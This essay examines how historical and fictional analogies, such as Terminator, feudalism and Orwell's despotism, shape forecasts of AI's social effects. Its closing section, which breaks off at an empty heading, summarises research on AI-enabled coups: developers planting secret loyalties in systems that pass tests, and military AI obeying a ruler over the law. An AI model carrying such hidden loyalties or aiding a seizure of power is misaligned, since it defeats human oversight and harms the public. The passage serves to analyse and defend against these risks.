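# How historical and fictional analogies shape public forecasts of the society AI will bring

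## What a forecast by analogy is, and what it would mean for one to mislead

A forecast by analogy is a prediction about an unfamiliar case that someone draws from a familiar one. People often forecast artificial intelligence (AI) this way, and when they are forecasting society rather than the technology, the familiar case tends to be a whole social order from history or fiction. Commentators liken a future with advanced AI to feudalism, with the owners of AI as lords; to despotism, with AI as the instrument or the holder of absolute rule; or to an ecosystem, in which many AI systems compete and adapt. Such comparisons make a hard question easier to picture. Whether they also make the answers worse is an empirical matter, and it depends on what "worse" means.

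Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, gives a short example of a forecast by analogy. When he asks people to suppose that someone builds a very smart AI, a typical reply is "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?" The source is the world of the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors. The target is the real future in which someone builds such an AI. The causal relation carried over is that a machine that capable turns on its makers. The prediction is nuclear war, followed by a world split between machines and a human resistance.

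Changing the source of an analogy changes the prediction, even though nothing about the target has changed. An essay for the Rockefeller Foundation describes a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, who imagined a "cybernetic forest" where deer stroll past computers and benevolent machines watch over people. A reader who starts from Brautigan's poem expects AI to care for people, while one who starts from *The Terminator* expects it to attack them.

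An *analogy* is reasoning that applies relations from a familiar case, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. *Metaphor* is an overlapping term. *AI is Like…*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI that lists 55 comparisons used for AI, defines a metaphor as an implied comparison between unlike things and an analogy as a non-literal comparison with a predictive or explanatory effect. It then uses the words almost interchangeably, because people seem to process the two in similar ways. For forecasting, the predictive effect is what matters. "Data is the new oil" is a metaphor, and it becomes a forecast by analogy when someone infers from it that a few companies will own the sources of data.

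A *template* is a source that consists of a whole social order from history or fiction, with its roles and plot, which someone uses to picture AI's future. The forecaster draws from it a *social form*, meaning who holds power in a society with advanced AI, who depends on whom, and by what rules. A *reference class* is a set of comparable past cases whose outcomes give a starting probability. For example, if six of thirty technologies that gave one group a large military advantage led to lasting one-man rule, the starting probability of such rule would be 20% (the numbers are invented). A template offers one vivid case, without the set of comparable cases needed to calculate such a probability.

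*Public forecast* covers claims about the future that members of the public make, for instance in surveys, and claims that commentators, companies and researchers make to the public. A survey answer is evidence of what someone thinks, perhaps loosely, while a company may make a statement for reasons other than prediction. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that researchers and companies gain from words such as "agent" and "reasoning", which have a narrow technical sense and a rich everyday one. The everyday sense attracts attention and investment, and researchers and companies can fall back on the technical sense when critics object. The argument rests on examples of usage, so it bears more on incentives than on what the public ends up believing.

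### Surface and structural similarity

*Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner's influential account of how people interpret analogies, starts from the observation that a good analogy need not have much in common with its target. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to power something. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the analogy would be just as good if their shapes differed.

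In her theory, people represent a situation as objects, attributes of objects, and relations between objects. An attribute takes one argument, as in LARGE(x). A relation takes two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation takes whole propositions as arguments: CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that one event brings about another. To interpret an analogy, a person pairs objects in the source (b₁, b₂ and so on) with objects in the target (t₁, t₂ and so on), and then follows three rules:

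- Discard attributes: A(bᵢ) does not become A(tᵢ).
- Try to preserve relations: R(bᵢ, bⱼ) becomes R(tᵢ, tⱼ).
- Among relations, favour those that form a connected system under higher-order relations such as cause. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle.

Gentner's example is the comparison of the atom with the solar system, in which the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet. The sun's yellow color doesn't carry over because it is an attribute of one object rather than a relation between objects. "More massive than" and "hotter than" are both relations, but only the first carries over, because mass belongs to the same system as attraction, distance and revolution. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet; temperature has no such effect. The atom and the solar system therefore have *structural similarity*, which is likeness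 in the causal relations that produce the outcome. *Surface similarity* is likeness in appearance, names or setting that need not affect the outcome. Gentner's example is a sunflower, which looks like the sun but explains almost nothing about it.

In *The Terminator*, the metal skeleton is an attribute, and looking like it would not make a real robot more dangerous. The relation worth testing is that greater capability leads a machine to attack its makers.

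Gentner's rules depend only on form, so a person can follow them correctly and reach a false conclusion. She accepts this, and treats whether to believe the inferences as a separate question from how people generate them. Her recent encyclopedia entry, Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, sets out the checks. An inference must be structurally consistent, it must not contradict what people already know about the target, and, if they have a goal, it should be relevant to that goal. The check against known facts is weaker for a society that does not yet exist than it would be in physics, because many of the events that would contradict a bad inference have not happened.

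### Why the source that comes to mind may be the wrong one

People can only draw an analogy from a source they have thought of, and they seem to recall sources using different criteria from the ones they use to judge them. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) had 30 MIT students read 32 short stories. About a week later, the students read 18 new stories and wrote down any of the earlier ones they were reminded of.

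One of the original stories is about Karla, an old hawk. A hunter with featherless arrows shoots at her and misses, she offers him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. In its surface match, an eagle gives some of her feathers to a sportsman, who later shoots her down with a bolt that carries them. In its analogy, a small country called Zerdia survives a badly aimed missile attack and offers to sell its computers to the attacker, which promises peace.

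Surface matches reminded students of the original story 78% of the time, analogies 44%, and stories that shared only the events 25%. The students then rated how well one story supported conclusions about the other, on a scale from 1 to 5. Analogies averaged 4.40 and surface matches 2.80. Recall and rated soundness had no significant correlation (r = 0.15). The rating instructions had warned against superficial resemblance, which could have skewed the scores, so the researchers removed the warning in their next experiment. They report the same split between recall and rated soundness across the series. In a recognition test, people could tell the candidates apart by their relational structure, so they had not simply forgotten the plots.

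Critics objected that recalling stories supplied by experimenters is a poor test of ordinary memory. Gentner thinks a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino settles the point. It used popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to find a persuasive analogy for a new scenario. 70% recalled the film and used it when the scenario resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the scenario resembled it mostly in its underlying structure.

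Someone arguing about AI is in a similar position, drawing on films and half-remembered history to understand a new case. These experiments concern single episodes, so we can only infer that people choose analogies for a whole society in the same way. If they do, talk of robots will remind people of robot films, whether or not the films include the causes at work in the real case.

Surface likeness can be a good guide. In a study by Ross that Gentner and colleagues review, students learned principles of probability through stories. When a later problem reused a familiar storyline, students did better if the problem needed the principle they had learned with that story, and worse if it needed a different one. In ordinary life, things that look alike often work alike, and experts get better at recalling cases by their structure. Both facts may be of limited help in forecasting societies with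 advanced AI, because nobody has observed enough of them to learn which resemblances matter.

### Influence and distortion

A person's *imagination* (what they can picture) differs from their *expectation* (what they think likely). Yudkowsky points out that people who had watched the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war, but some of them argue as if the war had happened on another planet much like Earth. "The movie is not believed, but it is cognitively available", he writes. A survey that asks people to describe a future with AI therefore measures imagination. To measure expectation, it must also ask how likely they think that future is. At least one interview study measures the two separately.

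An analogy *influences* a forecast if it changes the forecast in any way. It *distorts* the forecast if the change makes it less accurate or less coherent, or leads the forecaster to overlook possibilities that the evidence leaves open. The Institute for Law & AI cites a 2011 experiment on descriptions of crime. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public-health measures, although a smaller majority of them still favored law and order. The metaphor influenced their recommendations, but it distorted them only if it moved people away from a better answer, and the shift in preferences doesn't show which answer was better. The Institute adds that an analogy cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. This is reasonable for choosing a regulatory frame but too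 lenient for a forecast, because a prediction can be checked against events.

In an invented example, two groups estimate the chance that a handful of AI owners will hold most political power in 2050. One group first reads a comparison with feudal lords and answers 40%, while the other reads nothing and answers 20%. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If the owners do end up in power, the analogy improved the forecast, because the readers score (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 and the others score 0.64. If they do not, the analogy made it worse, because the readers score 0.16 and the others 0.04. In expectation, moving from 20% to 40% improves the score whenever the true chance is above 30%. Comparing the two groups shows that the analogy influenced the forecast, but it can't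 show whether the analogy misled the readers, because it doesn't measure the true chance.

The most obvious way for an analogy to mislead is by producing a wrong probability, but for distant forecasts this is also the hardest error to prove. Incoherent probabilities can be caught sooner. Suppose a person defines feudal, despotic and ecosystem futures so that only one can come true, then gives them probabilities of 50%, 40% and 40%. These add up to 130%, so at least one is too high whatever happens. Analogies can also lead to a subtler incoherence, because each one bundles several claims together. "A few companies control AI" is at least as probable as "a few companies control AI and ordinary people owe them service in return for protection", since the longer claim adds a condition. But the longer claim may feel likelier because it is more like a story.

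The remaining danger is that a forecaster sets sensible odds between two futures and never considers the one that arrives. Yudkowsky complains that journalists ask him whether the future will resemble the film *2001* or the film *A.I.* The Rockefeller Foundation essay describes how officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration argued in 1965 over whether Vietnam was "more like Munich", the 1938 concession to Hitler, or "more like Korea", a quagmire to avoid. The Munich comparison favored escalation. The essay judges both comparisons misleading. That verdict is made in hindsight and isn't a measurement, but the case illustrates how people arguing over which comparison fits can fail to consider that neither does.

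### Fiction as a source

Historical events happened, so someone can count how often an arrangement led to an outcome. Screenwriters choose events because they make a story, so the share of AI films that end in war reflects the preferences of studios and audiences and is no evidence of how often AI leads to war. Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example that hardly any films show humankind suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor, though that ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes repel an army of robots. People also remember history selectively. Munich comes to mind because it is famous, but it can support a probability estimate only when someone also counts the less memorable cases.

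Yudkowsky argues that correcting for dramatic plots would not be enough, because a story cannot express uncertainty. Characters may be ignorant, but the author has to commit to a single sequence of events, down to the colour of somebody's earrings. Yudkowsky parodies a story that tries to express uncertainty with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

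Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put humans into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped the step that requires almost all the evidence, which is singling out that claim from its rivals. The film provides none of that evidence. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. If a claim this specific starts at odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, it takes 98 bits to reach 1 to 4, where it starts to deserve discussion, and only a handful more to become nearly certain.

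He also thinks that starting from *The Matrix* leads people to discuss robot armies and who will win, instead of better questions such as how many kinds of mind the term "artificial intelligence" could cover. His evidence is conversation and introspection. He once caught himself defending a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as though the man had existed, protesting that the character only seemed weak because he had lost most of his hardware. The anecdote is telling, but it does not measure how much a film changes anyone's probability estimates.

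A 2010 reply on the forum LessWrong, *fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, concedes that fiction provides little evidence but defends it as a source of insight, mainly hypotheses that readers hadn't considered and should give a non-negligible prior probability. This helps people because, unlike a reasoner with unlimited computing power, they haven't already considered every hypothesis. On this view, a novel can work like a thought experiment by setting up a case and letting readers follow the consequences, but they still need other grounds for judging how likely the case is.

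Philosophers disagree about how closely fictions resemble thought experiments. Borstner and Todorović, in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, reject the claim that fictions are thought experiments, while Fisher, in *In defence of fictional examples*, argues that examples from fiction can benefit philosophy in certain circumstances. The forecaster needs only the claim that a story can add a possibility to those being considered, which seems hard to deny. This claim is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about probabilities. Whether a template widens or narrows the range of possibilities a person considers probably depends on how many they had in mind beforehand.

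One commenter on the LessWrong post thought even this was too generous, since people could ask directly what might happen instead of asking which setting would suit an entertaining story. Another said Orwell's *1984* had seemed an amazingly useful new perspective when they read it, but in retrospect had made them too paranoid.

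## The feudal analogy: owners of AI as lords

In the feudal analogy, a few companies own the AI systems that everyone else depends on and set the terms everyone else lives under. The comparison is older than current AI. Political theorist Jodi Dean's *The Neofeudalising Tendency of Communicative Capitalism* notes that in 2010 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier described the owners of cloud platforms as lords and their users as peasants. Writer Evgeny Morozov's *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022) cites an earlier example from 1995, when the legal scholar Peter Drahos warned of "information feudalism". Drahos imagined the world of 2015 and argued that patents on abstract things such as algorithms would multiply private, arbitrary power. Morozov dislikes feudal comparisons but thinks Drahos "got virtually everything right". This is one reader's judgment of one forecast, but it suggests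 that a feudal comparison can accompany a good prediction.

### Who forecasts a feudal order

The best-known version comes from Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister. In *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* (2026), he attributes the new lords' power to *cloud capital*, meaning networked machines that make nothing for sale but let their owners collect rent by dealing directly with users. Rent here means income from controlling access to something rather than producing it. In his example, a customer teaches Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, her tastes, its advice improves, and she comes to trust it. When she buys an electric bicycle it recommends, Amazon keeps up to 40% of the price, though it had no part in making the bicycle.

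Varoufakis denies that history is going backwards. He argues that feudal wealth came mainly from passive assets such as land, whereas technology companies invest enormous sums in machines, and that capital is more dominant than ever. Cloud rent existed before ChatGPT, but he expects AI to increase it, because people will grow so attached to an assistant that remembers their lives perfectly that switching to another will be "closer to a heart-wrenching divorce" than to finding a new shop.

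Dean (2020), in *Neofeudalism*, focuses more on political authority. She lists four features of the emerging order: sovereignty split among private holders, new lords and peasants, a divide between protected centres and neglected hinterlands, and a mood of catastrophe. She said then that today's capitalism does not reproduce every feature of European feudalism. Her publisher goes further in describing her later book, *Capital's Grave*, calling feudalism "the operating system for the present".

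Joel Kotkin, a conservative writer on cities, uses the same word but has different politics. In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), he argues that the leading technology companies are more powerful than any state except China. He compares their owners, in their dealings with elected leaders, to the barons who made King John accept Magna Carta in 1215. Dean's essay describes an earlier forecast by Kotkin, in which people who own nothing survive by serving high earners as assistants, trainers, nannies, cooks and cleaners. Kotkin's remedy was to subsidise and deregulate industries such as housing, oil and cars, whereas Varoufakis wants society to own the machines.

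A fourth version circulated in and around the technology industry in 2025 and 2026. People talked, often half-jokingly, of escaping the "permanent underclass", meaning those who would own no significant capital when AI became able to do most paid work and would then have no way to earn any. They often left out lords and fiefs but kept the idea of a hereditary divide between owners and everyone else.

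The feudal analogy draws some of its imagery from fiction. In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), an emperor grants planets to noble houses as fiefs, and the houses fight over the only planet that produces a drug needed for space travel. In Neal Stephenson's cyberpunk novel *Snow Crash* (1992), the American government is weak, and many private enclaves run their own security and make their own rules.

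The forecasts use the same name for different social forms, and they disagree about what the owners will still want from ordinary people. For Varoufakis, the owners want unpaid activity on platforms as well as wage labour. In Kotkin's earlier work they want personal service, and in the underclass version they may want nothing.

### What historians dispute

Schoolbooks describe feudalism as a pyramid. A king grants land, called a fief, to vassals who swear loyalty and owe him military service, and peasants at the bottom work the land. This combines two different relationships. A vassal was a free person, usually of some standing and often armed, who entered an honourable relationship with a lord. A serf was an unfree peasant who owed a lord labour or payments and usually inherited that status. Writers on AI often merge the two. The Washington Post's *It's hard to read this book and deny its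 power* (2024), a review of Varoufakis's book, describes a vassal who "labored for a lord" and was bound to his land, but those conditions describe a serf.

Many historians doubt that the pyramid ever existed as one system. Elizabeth Brown, in *The Tyranny of a Construct* (1974), urged her colleagues to give up the word "feudalism". She argued that it covered arrangements that varied widely between regions and centuries, and that historians who started from the model tended to judge real societies by how closely they matched it. Susan Reynolds, in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994), argued that much of the model came from lawyers and scholars of the later Middle Ages and afterwards, who imposed order on earlier evidence that did not support it. Dean accepts the criticism. She calls the idea of a single European feudalism a fiction and says different feudalisms developed under different pressures.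 Patelis (2024), in *Have I Got News for You*, criticizes neofeudalism as a neo-romantic project that turns the European past into a universal future.

The dispute makes "feudalism" hard for forecasters to use as a reference class. Nobody can count how many feudal societies lasted, or say how they ended, without first settling which societies were feudal. Particular relationships, such as a lord's right to hold a court, are much better documented, and forecasters can still compare them with the present. Morozov similarly suggests naming one feudal dynamic and checking whether it is recurring, which supports a weaker but clearer claim than "feudalism is back."

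Morozov explains that Marxists usually treat feudalism as an economic system in which lords take part of what peasants produce, and contrast the peasant with the wage worker. Other historians who use the term tend to treat it as a political system of personal dependence and private force, and contrast the feudal subject with the citizen who has rights and can appeal. A forecast that AI will bring feudalism could therefore mean that wages will matter less, that courts will matter less, or both, so people who make this forecast have to say which they mean.

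### The argument and its premises

None of these writers sets out the argument in quite this way, but it comes to roughly the following:

1. The owners of AI control something that everyone needs.
2. Users, workers and smaller firms cannot leave.
3. The owners' income comes as rent.
4. Private owners take over public powers.

If all four hold, most people will live as dependents of a few owners.

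Land fits the claim about control well, because everyone in an agricultural society depended on it for food. AI isn't yet that essential, although it could become so if most businesses and public services came to run on it. But medieval lords rarely owned land as fully as a company owns its data centres. A lord might hold a field from a superior in return for service, while peasants held their plots in it from him by custom. As Morozov notes, peasants had their own tools and animals and the use of common land, so they could produce their own food, and the lord seldom interfered in how they did it. A firm that runs on a rented AI model may have no such resources of its own, and would then depend on the model's owner for the means of production more than a peasant depended on a lord.

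Dean explains how control becomes concentrated using the physicist Albert-László Barabási's work on networks, in which people prefer to link to whatever is already well connected. In her summary, the most popular item typically gets twice as many links as the second, which gets twice as many as the third. The resulting hierarchy is steep but grows out of free choices, whereas a medieval lord's position rested on inheritance, custom and force. The similarity in shape is superficial and gives no reason to expect the two hierarchies to last equally long or end in the same way.

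### Whether people can leave

In England, a serf legally needed the lord's permission to live away from the manor, and usually paid for it. The lord could try to recover a serf who ran away. Many serfs left anyway, and Varoufakis himself points out that lords lured peasants from their rivals by offering better terms.

No law ties people to Amazon or ChatGPT. Varoufakis quotes a critic, Snow, who objects that users "really can leave platforms, and do so all the time". Varoufakis answers that this freedom is only formal. Every post, purchase and rating makes the platform more useful to the person who supplied it, so users make it harder for themselves to leave. He says that Uber encourages drivers to borrow money for better cars and then cuts their pay, which leaves indebted drivers afraid to try another app. If that account is accurate, the drivers' situation resembles debt bondage more than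 serfdom.

Users therefore lose something by leaving, as people can when they leave a mortgage or a pension scheme, and the disagreement is over how much they must stand to lose before "serf" is the right word. Varoufakis's reasoning elsewhere suggests a standard. He rejects the popular idea that data is the new land, because a law giving people property rights over their data would dissolve the companies' power, and a transformation that a "Bill of Digital Rights" could undo can't have been very deep. A law that forced platforms to let users take their contacts, ratings and history to a competitor might weaken the cloud fiefs he describes in the same way. He could reply that no law can transfer someone's trust in an assistant, but his case would then depend on an attachment that he predicts but has not measured.

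Data on AI models is easier to find than data on attachment. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index and tracks which model scores highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, so some of these changes fall within the margin of error.

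Followers are also fairly close behind. Epoch AI estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four months on average, compared with three months in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. The newer figure counts an open model as having caught up when its score is not significantly worse. If it must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best closed models. Smaller open models lag further, but the best ones that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

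These figures count against the idea that one owner holds something irreplaceable. Someone unhappy with an AI company can download a model about four months behind the best, but a medieval tenant had no similar substitute for his lord's land. The figures are much weaker evidence that power is dispersed, partly because Epoch counts models and not companies. Between April and November 2025, the lead passed from o3 to o3-pro to GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, all made by OpenAI. By Epoch's scores, every model that led between September 2024 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Epoch AI also finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. If three companies traded the lead every month, turnover would be very high, but everyone else would still be shut out. Great medieval families also displaced one another,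 often with little effect on their tenants.

A capability index also leaves out much of what gives a company power, such as its customers, its chips, and its control of the phones and app stores through which people reach AI. A business that downloads a large open model still needs hardware to run it, and may rent that from Amazon or Microsoft. It can switch suppliers and still depend on the large technology companies as a group.

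Varoufakis would not see the turnover as a problem for his theory. He argues that cheap competitors such as the Chinese company DeepSeek are destroying the profits from selling AI subscriptions, and that companies will either start collecting cloud rent or fail. On this view, fierce competition between models helps cause lock-in. Better evidence on whether users can leave would be how often people and businesses change AI providers, what they lose when they do, and whether platforms' commissions are rising.

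### Rent and coercion as ordinary capitalism

The claim about rent has provoked the sharpest dispute, mostly among Marxists. In the simple Marxist account that Morozov sets out, a lord openly takes the peasants' surplus, citing law or tradition and threatening violence. A capitalist doesn't need to threaten violence, because workers must sell their labour to live. By this reasoning, technology companies that collect rent look like lords.

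Morozov once called these companies' dominance a "hypermodern" feudalism, according to Dean, but in 2022 he objected that rent and coercion are ordinary features of capitalism. Slavery, colonial plunder and dispossession accompanied capitalism from the beginning. Making money without workers also doesn't make a firm a feudal landlord. An automated car wash, for example, employs nobody, but few people would call its owner a lord. Marx wrote that a capitalist with no workers would still earn profit, drawn from surplus produced elsewhere in the economy.

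The companies also spend far more than an idle landlord would. Morozov notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.6 billion on research and development in 2017 and $27.5 billion in 2020, and that Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020. In his view, Google is an ordinary capitalist business that produces one commodity, search results, and gives it away so that it can sell another, its users' attention, to advertisers.

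In his reply, Varoufakis concedes that rent has always been part of capitalism and that the companies invest heavily. But he denies that search results are commodities, since Marx reserved the term for things made for exchange and Google gives its results away. Broadcasters also gave programmes away and sold the audience to advertisers, but they couldn't hold a conversation with each viewer and adjust their advice to the answers. Varoufakis considers this power to change behaviour new, and he argues that it lets its owners replace markets instead of competing in them. The remaining question is whether rent is still secondary in a capitalist economy or has come to dominate it. He admits that this is hard to settle with data, because profits and rents are difficult to separate, and he calls the choice of label "a matter of judgement, not calculation".

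He does derive a forecast from the theory, but medieval history plays no part in it. Let *p* be the profit rate in the part of the economy that produces goods, and *r* the rate at which owners of cloud capital extract rent. Each has a threshold, *p*\* and *r*\*, and α and β are positive constants:

d*p*/d*t* = α(*r* − *r*\*)

d*r*/d*t* = β(*p*\* − *p*)

When rent extraction is above its threshold, capital moves from production into platforms, which raises the profit rate on the capital still in production. When profits are above their threshold, platforms have over-expanded and rent extraction falls. The two rates therefore rise and fall in a cycle, as the numbers of predators and prey do in some ecological models.

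On their own, these equations produce cycles that repeat forever at the same size, because β(*p* − *p*\*)² + α(*r* − *r*\*)² never changes. Varoufakis's long-run prediction that both rates collapse also requires both thresholds to decline as cloud capital accumulates. The first equation conflicts with the sentence that introduces it, in which profits fall when rent extraction passes its threshold. Reversing the sign to match that sentence would eliminate the cycles, and from almost any starting point one rate would grow without limit while the other shrank. Varoufakis offers the model to illustrate a mechanism and says it can't predict timing.

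The word "feudal" thus adds little to the prediction, but it does affect how people receive it. Varoufakis acknowledges this, saying a new term can "jolt our collective imagination". Morozov reports that a video of Varoufakis discussing techno-feudalism with the philosopher Slavoj Žižek drew more than 300,000 views in three weeks, which shows that the idea is popular but not that it changed anyone's forecast. The risk is that people will carry over the parts of feudalism that Varoufakis rejects, such as a return to the past or an idle landowning class, because those are the parts they already know.

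### Private owners and public powers

A medieval lord could hold a court, collect dues and lead armed men. Historians such as Perry Anderson call this parcelised sovereignty, because many lords each held a piece of it. A platform that makes and enforces its own rules has a similar kind of power. The Washington Post notes that people who earn their living through cloud platforms often have their accounts suspended for reasons unrelated to their work, or with no explanation. Someone who loses their income this way, with nobody to appeal to, fits the political meaning of feudalism quite closely. One difference is that the company's power rests on contracts and property rights, which a state can rewrite.

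Kotkin's evidence that the companies outrank states is weaker. He says that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy, Canada or Brazil. A company's market value estimates all its future profits, whereas the usual measure of a country's economy is one year's output, so the comparison mixes a stock with a flow. Neither number measures the ability to coerce people, which the barons at Runnymede had through their castles and knights.

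Morozov thinks the feudal analogy obscures the role of the state. Military and surveillance spending during the Cold War and the War on Terror helped build the American technology industry, and a former head of Google went on to lead a Pentagon advisory board. Weaker countries may have lost power to American companies, but it doesn't follow that the United States has. Varoufakis also departs from parcelised sovereignty, because he expects a single class of owners to gather financial, industrial, political and state power, and writes of capital achieving "a despotic power". Dean expects authority to fragment. Both call the result feudal, but authority can't concentrate and fragment at the same level of government, so evidence for one forecast will often be evidence against the other.

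### Lords needed peasants

The most important difference between medieval lords and owners of AI is that lords depended on workers, while owners of AI may not. A lord's land was worth little without people to work it. Between 1347 and 1351 the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, which made workers scarce. Lords with empty holdings had to compete for tenants by offering lower rents, lighter duties or more freedom. In England, Parliament tried to stop this with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, which ordered workers to accept pre-plague wages, but employers evaded it because they needed the workers. The Peasants' Revolt of 1381 failed, but serfdom had largely disappeared from England by about 1500.

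Scarcity did not guarantee this result. The historian Robert Brenner pointed out in 1976 that population also fell in much of eastern Europe, where lords later imposed a harsher serfdom. He attributed the difference to how well peasants could organise and how united the lords could remain. Still, lords in both regions needed labour, which gave peasants something to withhold.

Owners of AI that could replace human labour might not need workers. Suppose ten workers produce goods worth 100, and the owner's best alternative way of producing them costs 90. The workers can push their combined pay up towards 90 by threatening to leave together. If machines can do the same work for 5, the workers can't push their pay above 5, however well they organise. A disaster that halved the number of workers wouldn't help them either, because the owner would run more machines.

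The feudal analogy is too hopeful if the owners of AI have no use for other people's work. Medieval Europe would then be no basis for expecting the people at the bottom to have a plot of land, a lord with a reason to keep them alive and working, or some chance of better terms when labour is short. The owners would be more like a government that lives on oil revenue and has little need to tax its citizens. Machines that could do the work of soldiers and police would remove another reason to make concessions.

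This inference depends on AI replacing most human labour at low cost, which has not happened. Even if it did, people might keep other leverage as voters, customers or sources of data. In Varoufakis's theory, owners still depend on people, because platforms need users to build up cloud capital and only human labour creates the value from which owners draw their rent. Owners who displace workers therefore undermine their own income. The claim about labour relies on Marx's labour theory of value, which most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject. Kotkin's army of servants depends on the rich continuing to prefer human cooks and nannies. The underclass version requires neither assumption, so it is the bleakest and least feudal of the four.

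The lords in *Dune* still need people, even in the distant future, because Frank Herbert removed AI from their world. Long before the novel begins, humanity destroyed its thinking machines and banned building more, so the noble houses rely on human soldiers and workers, and on specialists trained to calculate like computers.

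## The despotic analogy: AI as an instrument or holder of absolute rule

If machines could do the work of soldiers and police, whoever commanded them would need the consent of far fewer people. Forecasters who start from this idea often compare the future to a despotism. They use the comparison for two forecasts, one in which a human ruler uses AI to make himself impossible to remove and one in which an AI rules.

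Evidence for the forecast that a dictator will rule through AI is often useless for the forecast that AI itself will rule. Political scientists have recorded how hundreds of human dictatorships ended, but there is no record of rule by AI. The precautions can also conflict. An AI that always obeys its operator would reassure someone who fears machine rule, but it is also what an aspiring dictator would want. A dictatorship that relies on AI could still turn into rule by AI, because a ruler who has replaced his soldiers and officials with machines has nobody left to restrain them if they stop obeying him.

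### Where the images come from

George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) is the source of much of the imagery for AI as a human ruler's instrument. Orwell drew on Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany to imagine a state in which the Party watches its members through telescreens, two-way televisions that most of them cannot switch off. In *1984 finally has arrived*, the economist Arnold Kling uses the novel's title to introduce a passage about AI surveillance by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, who write that "no one has to pay a software program to monitor people's text messages".

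Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a poor fit for the forecast that AI could let a ruler do without most of the people who carry out repression. A book within the novel puts the Inner Party at under 2% of the population and the "proles" at about 85%, which leaves roughly 13% for the Outer Party, whose members do the clerical work of repression. About one person in seven therefore belongs to the Party, and the regime needs people to monitor the telescreens. Someone who reasons from the novel may expect a mass party with an ideology, whereas the forecast points to a small group that controls a data centre. Only experiments could show whether the novel shifts its readers' expectations in that way.

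Most people who picture an AI ruler can draw on *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Neither film shows much government, because the machines treat people as enemies or a source of energy, not as subjects. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) offers a more abstract idea, the *singleton*, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. An AI, a dictator or a democratic world government could each be one. The definition doesn't specify who rules or how well, so a forecaster who assumes a singleton would be a despot is adding claims about the ruler's goals.

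Some writers look for those extra claims in history. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects past harms that resemble thirteen risks from superintelligent AI, and argues that when a much stronger party arrives, the weaker one "effectively loses all agency". A commenter agreed that the essay would have been better with examples of successful defence. Ethiopia's defeat of an invading Italian army in 1896 is one. Without such examples, the list shows that takeovers happen but not how often. A defender could answer that Italy's advantage over Ethiopia was tiny compared with a superintelligence's advantage over people. If so, the precedents are also less informative about AI.

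### The argument from replaceable enforcers

CNAS's *The Digital Dictators* (2020), the article that Kling quotes, describes how many people a state once needed to watch its population. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 regular employees. Estimates of its informants range from 500,000 to two million in a population of about 16 million, so even the lowest estimate is one person in 32. The regime fell anyway. On 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed forces waiting for them did not fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

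Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a check on even dictators' power, which is their dependence on other people. Dictators have needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to produce, who could all refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a very small group, or one person, could seize power, even in an established democracy.

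AI could help a leader or small group seize power in several ways. A head of state could deploy military AI that obeys him instead of the law. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that pass their tests, spread through the army and government, and later act for the people who made them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons. Proposed remedies include training AI to refuse to help with a coup, searching systems for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities.

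Replacing soldiers with machines removes the soldiers' ability to refuse orders, but machines that reject unlawful orders would restore that check. The argument therefore depends on whom the AI obeys as well as on what it can do. *The Great Compression* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, goes further, hypothesising that autonomous weapons, AI surveillance and automated propaganda need no human cooperation, so the resulting order may be "uniquely resistant to revolution". The preprint calls this order neo-feudal, but its reason for expecting stability is the same one others give for expecting despotism.

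### What a ruler has to pay

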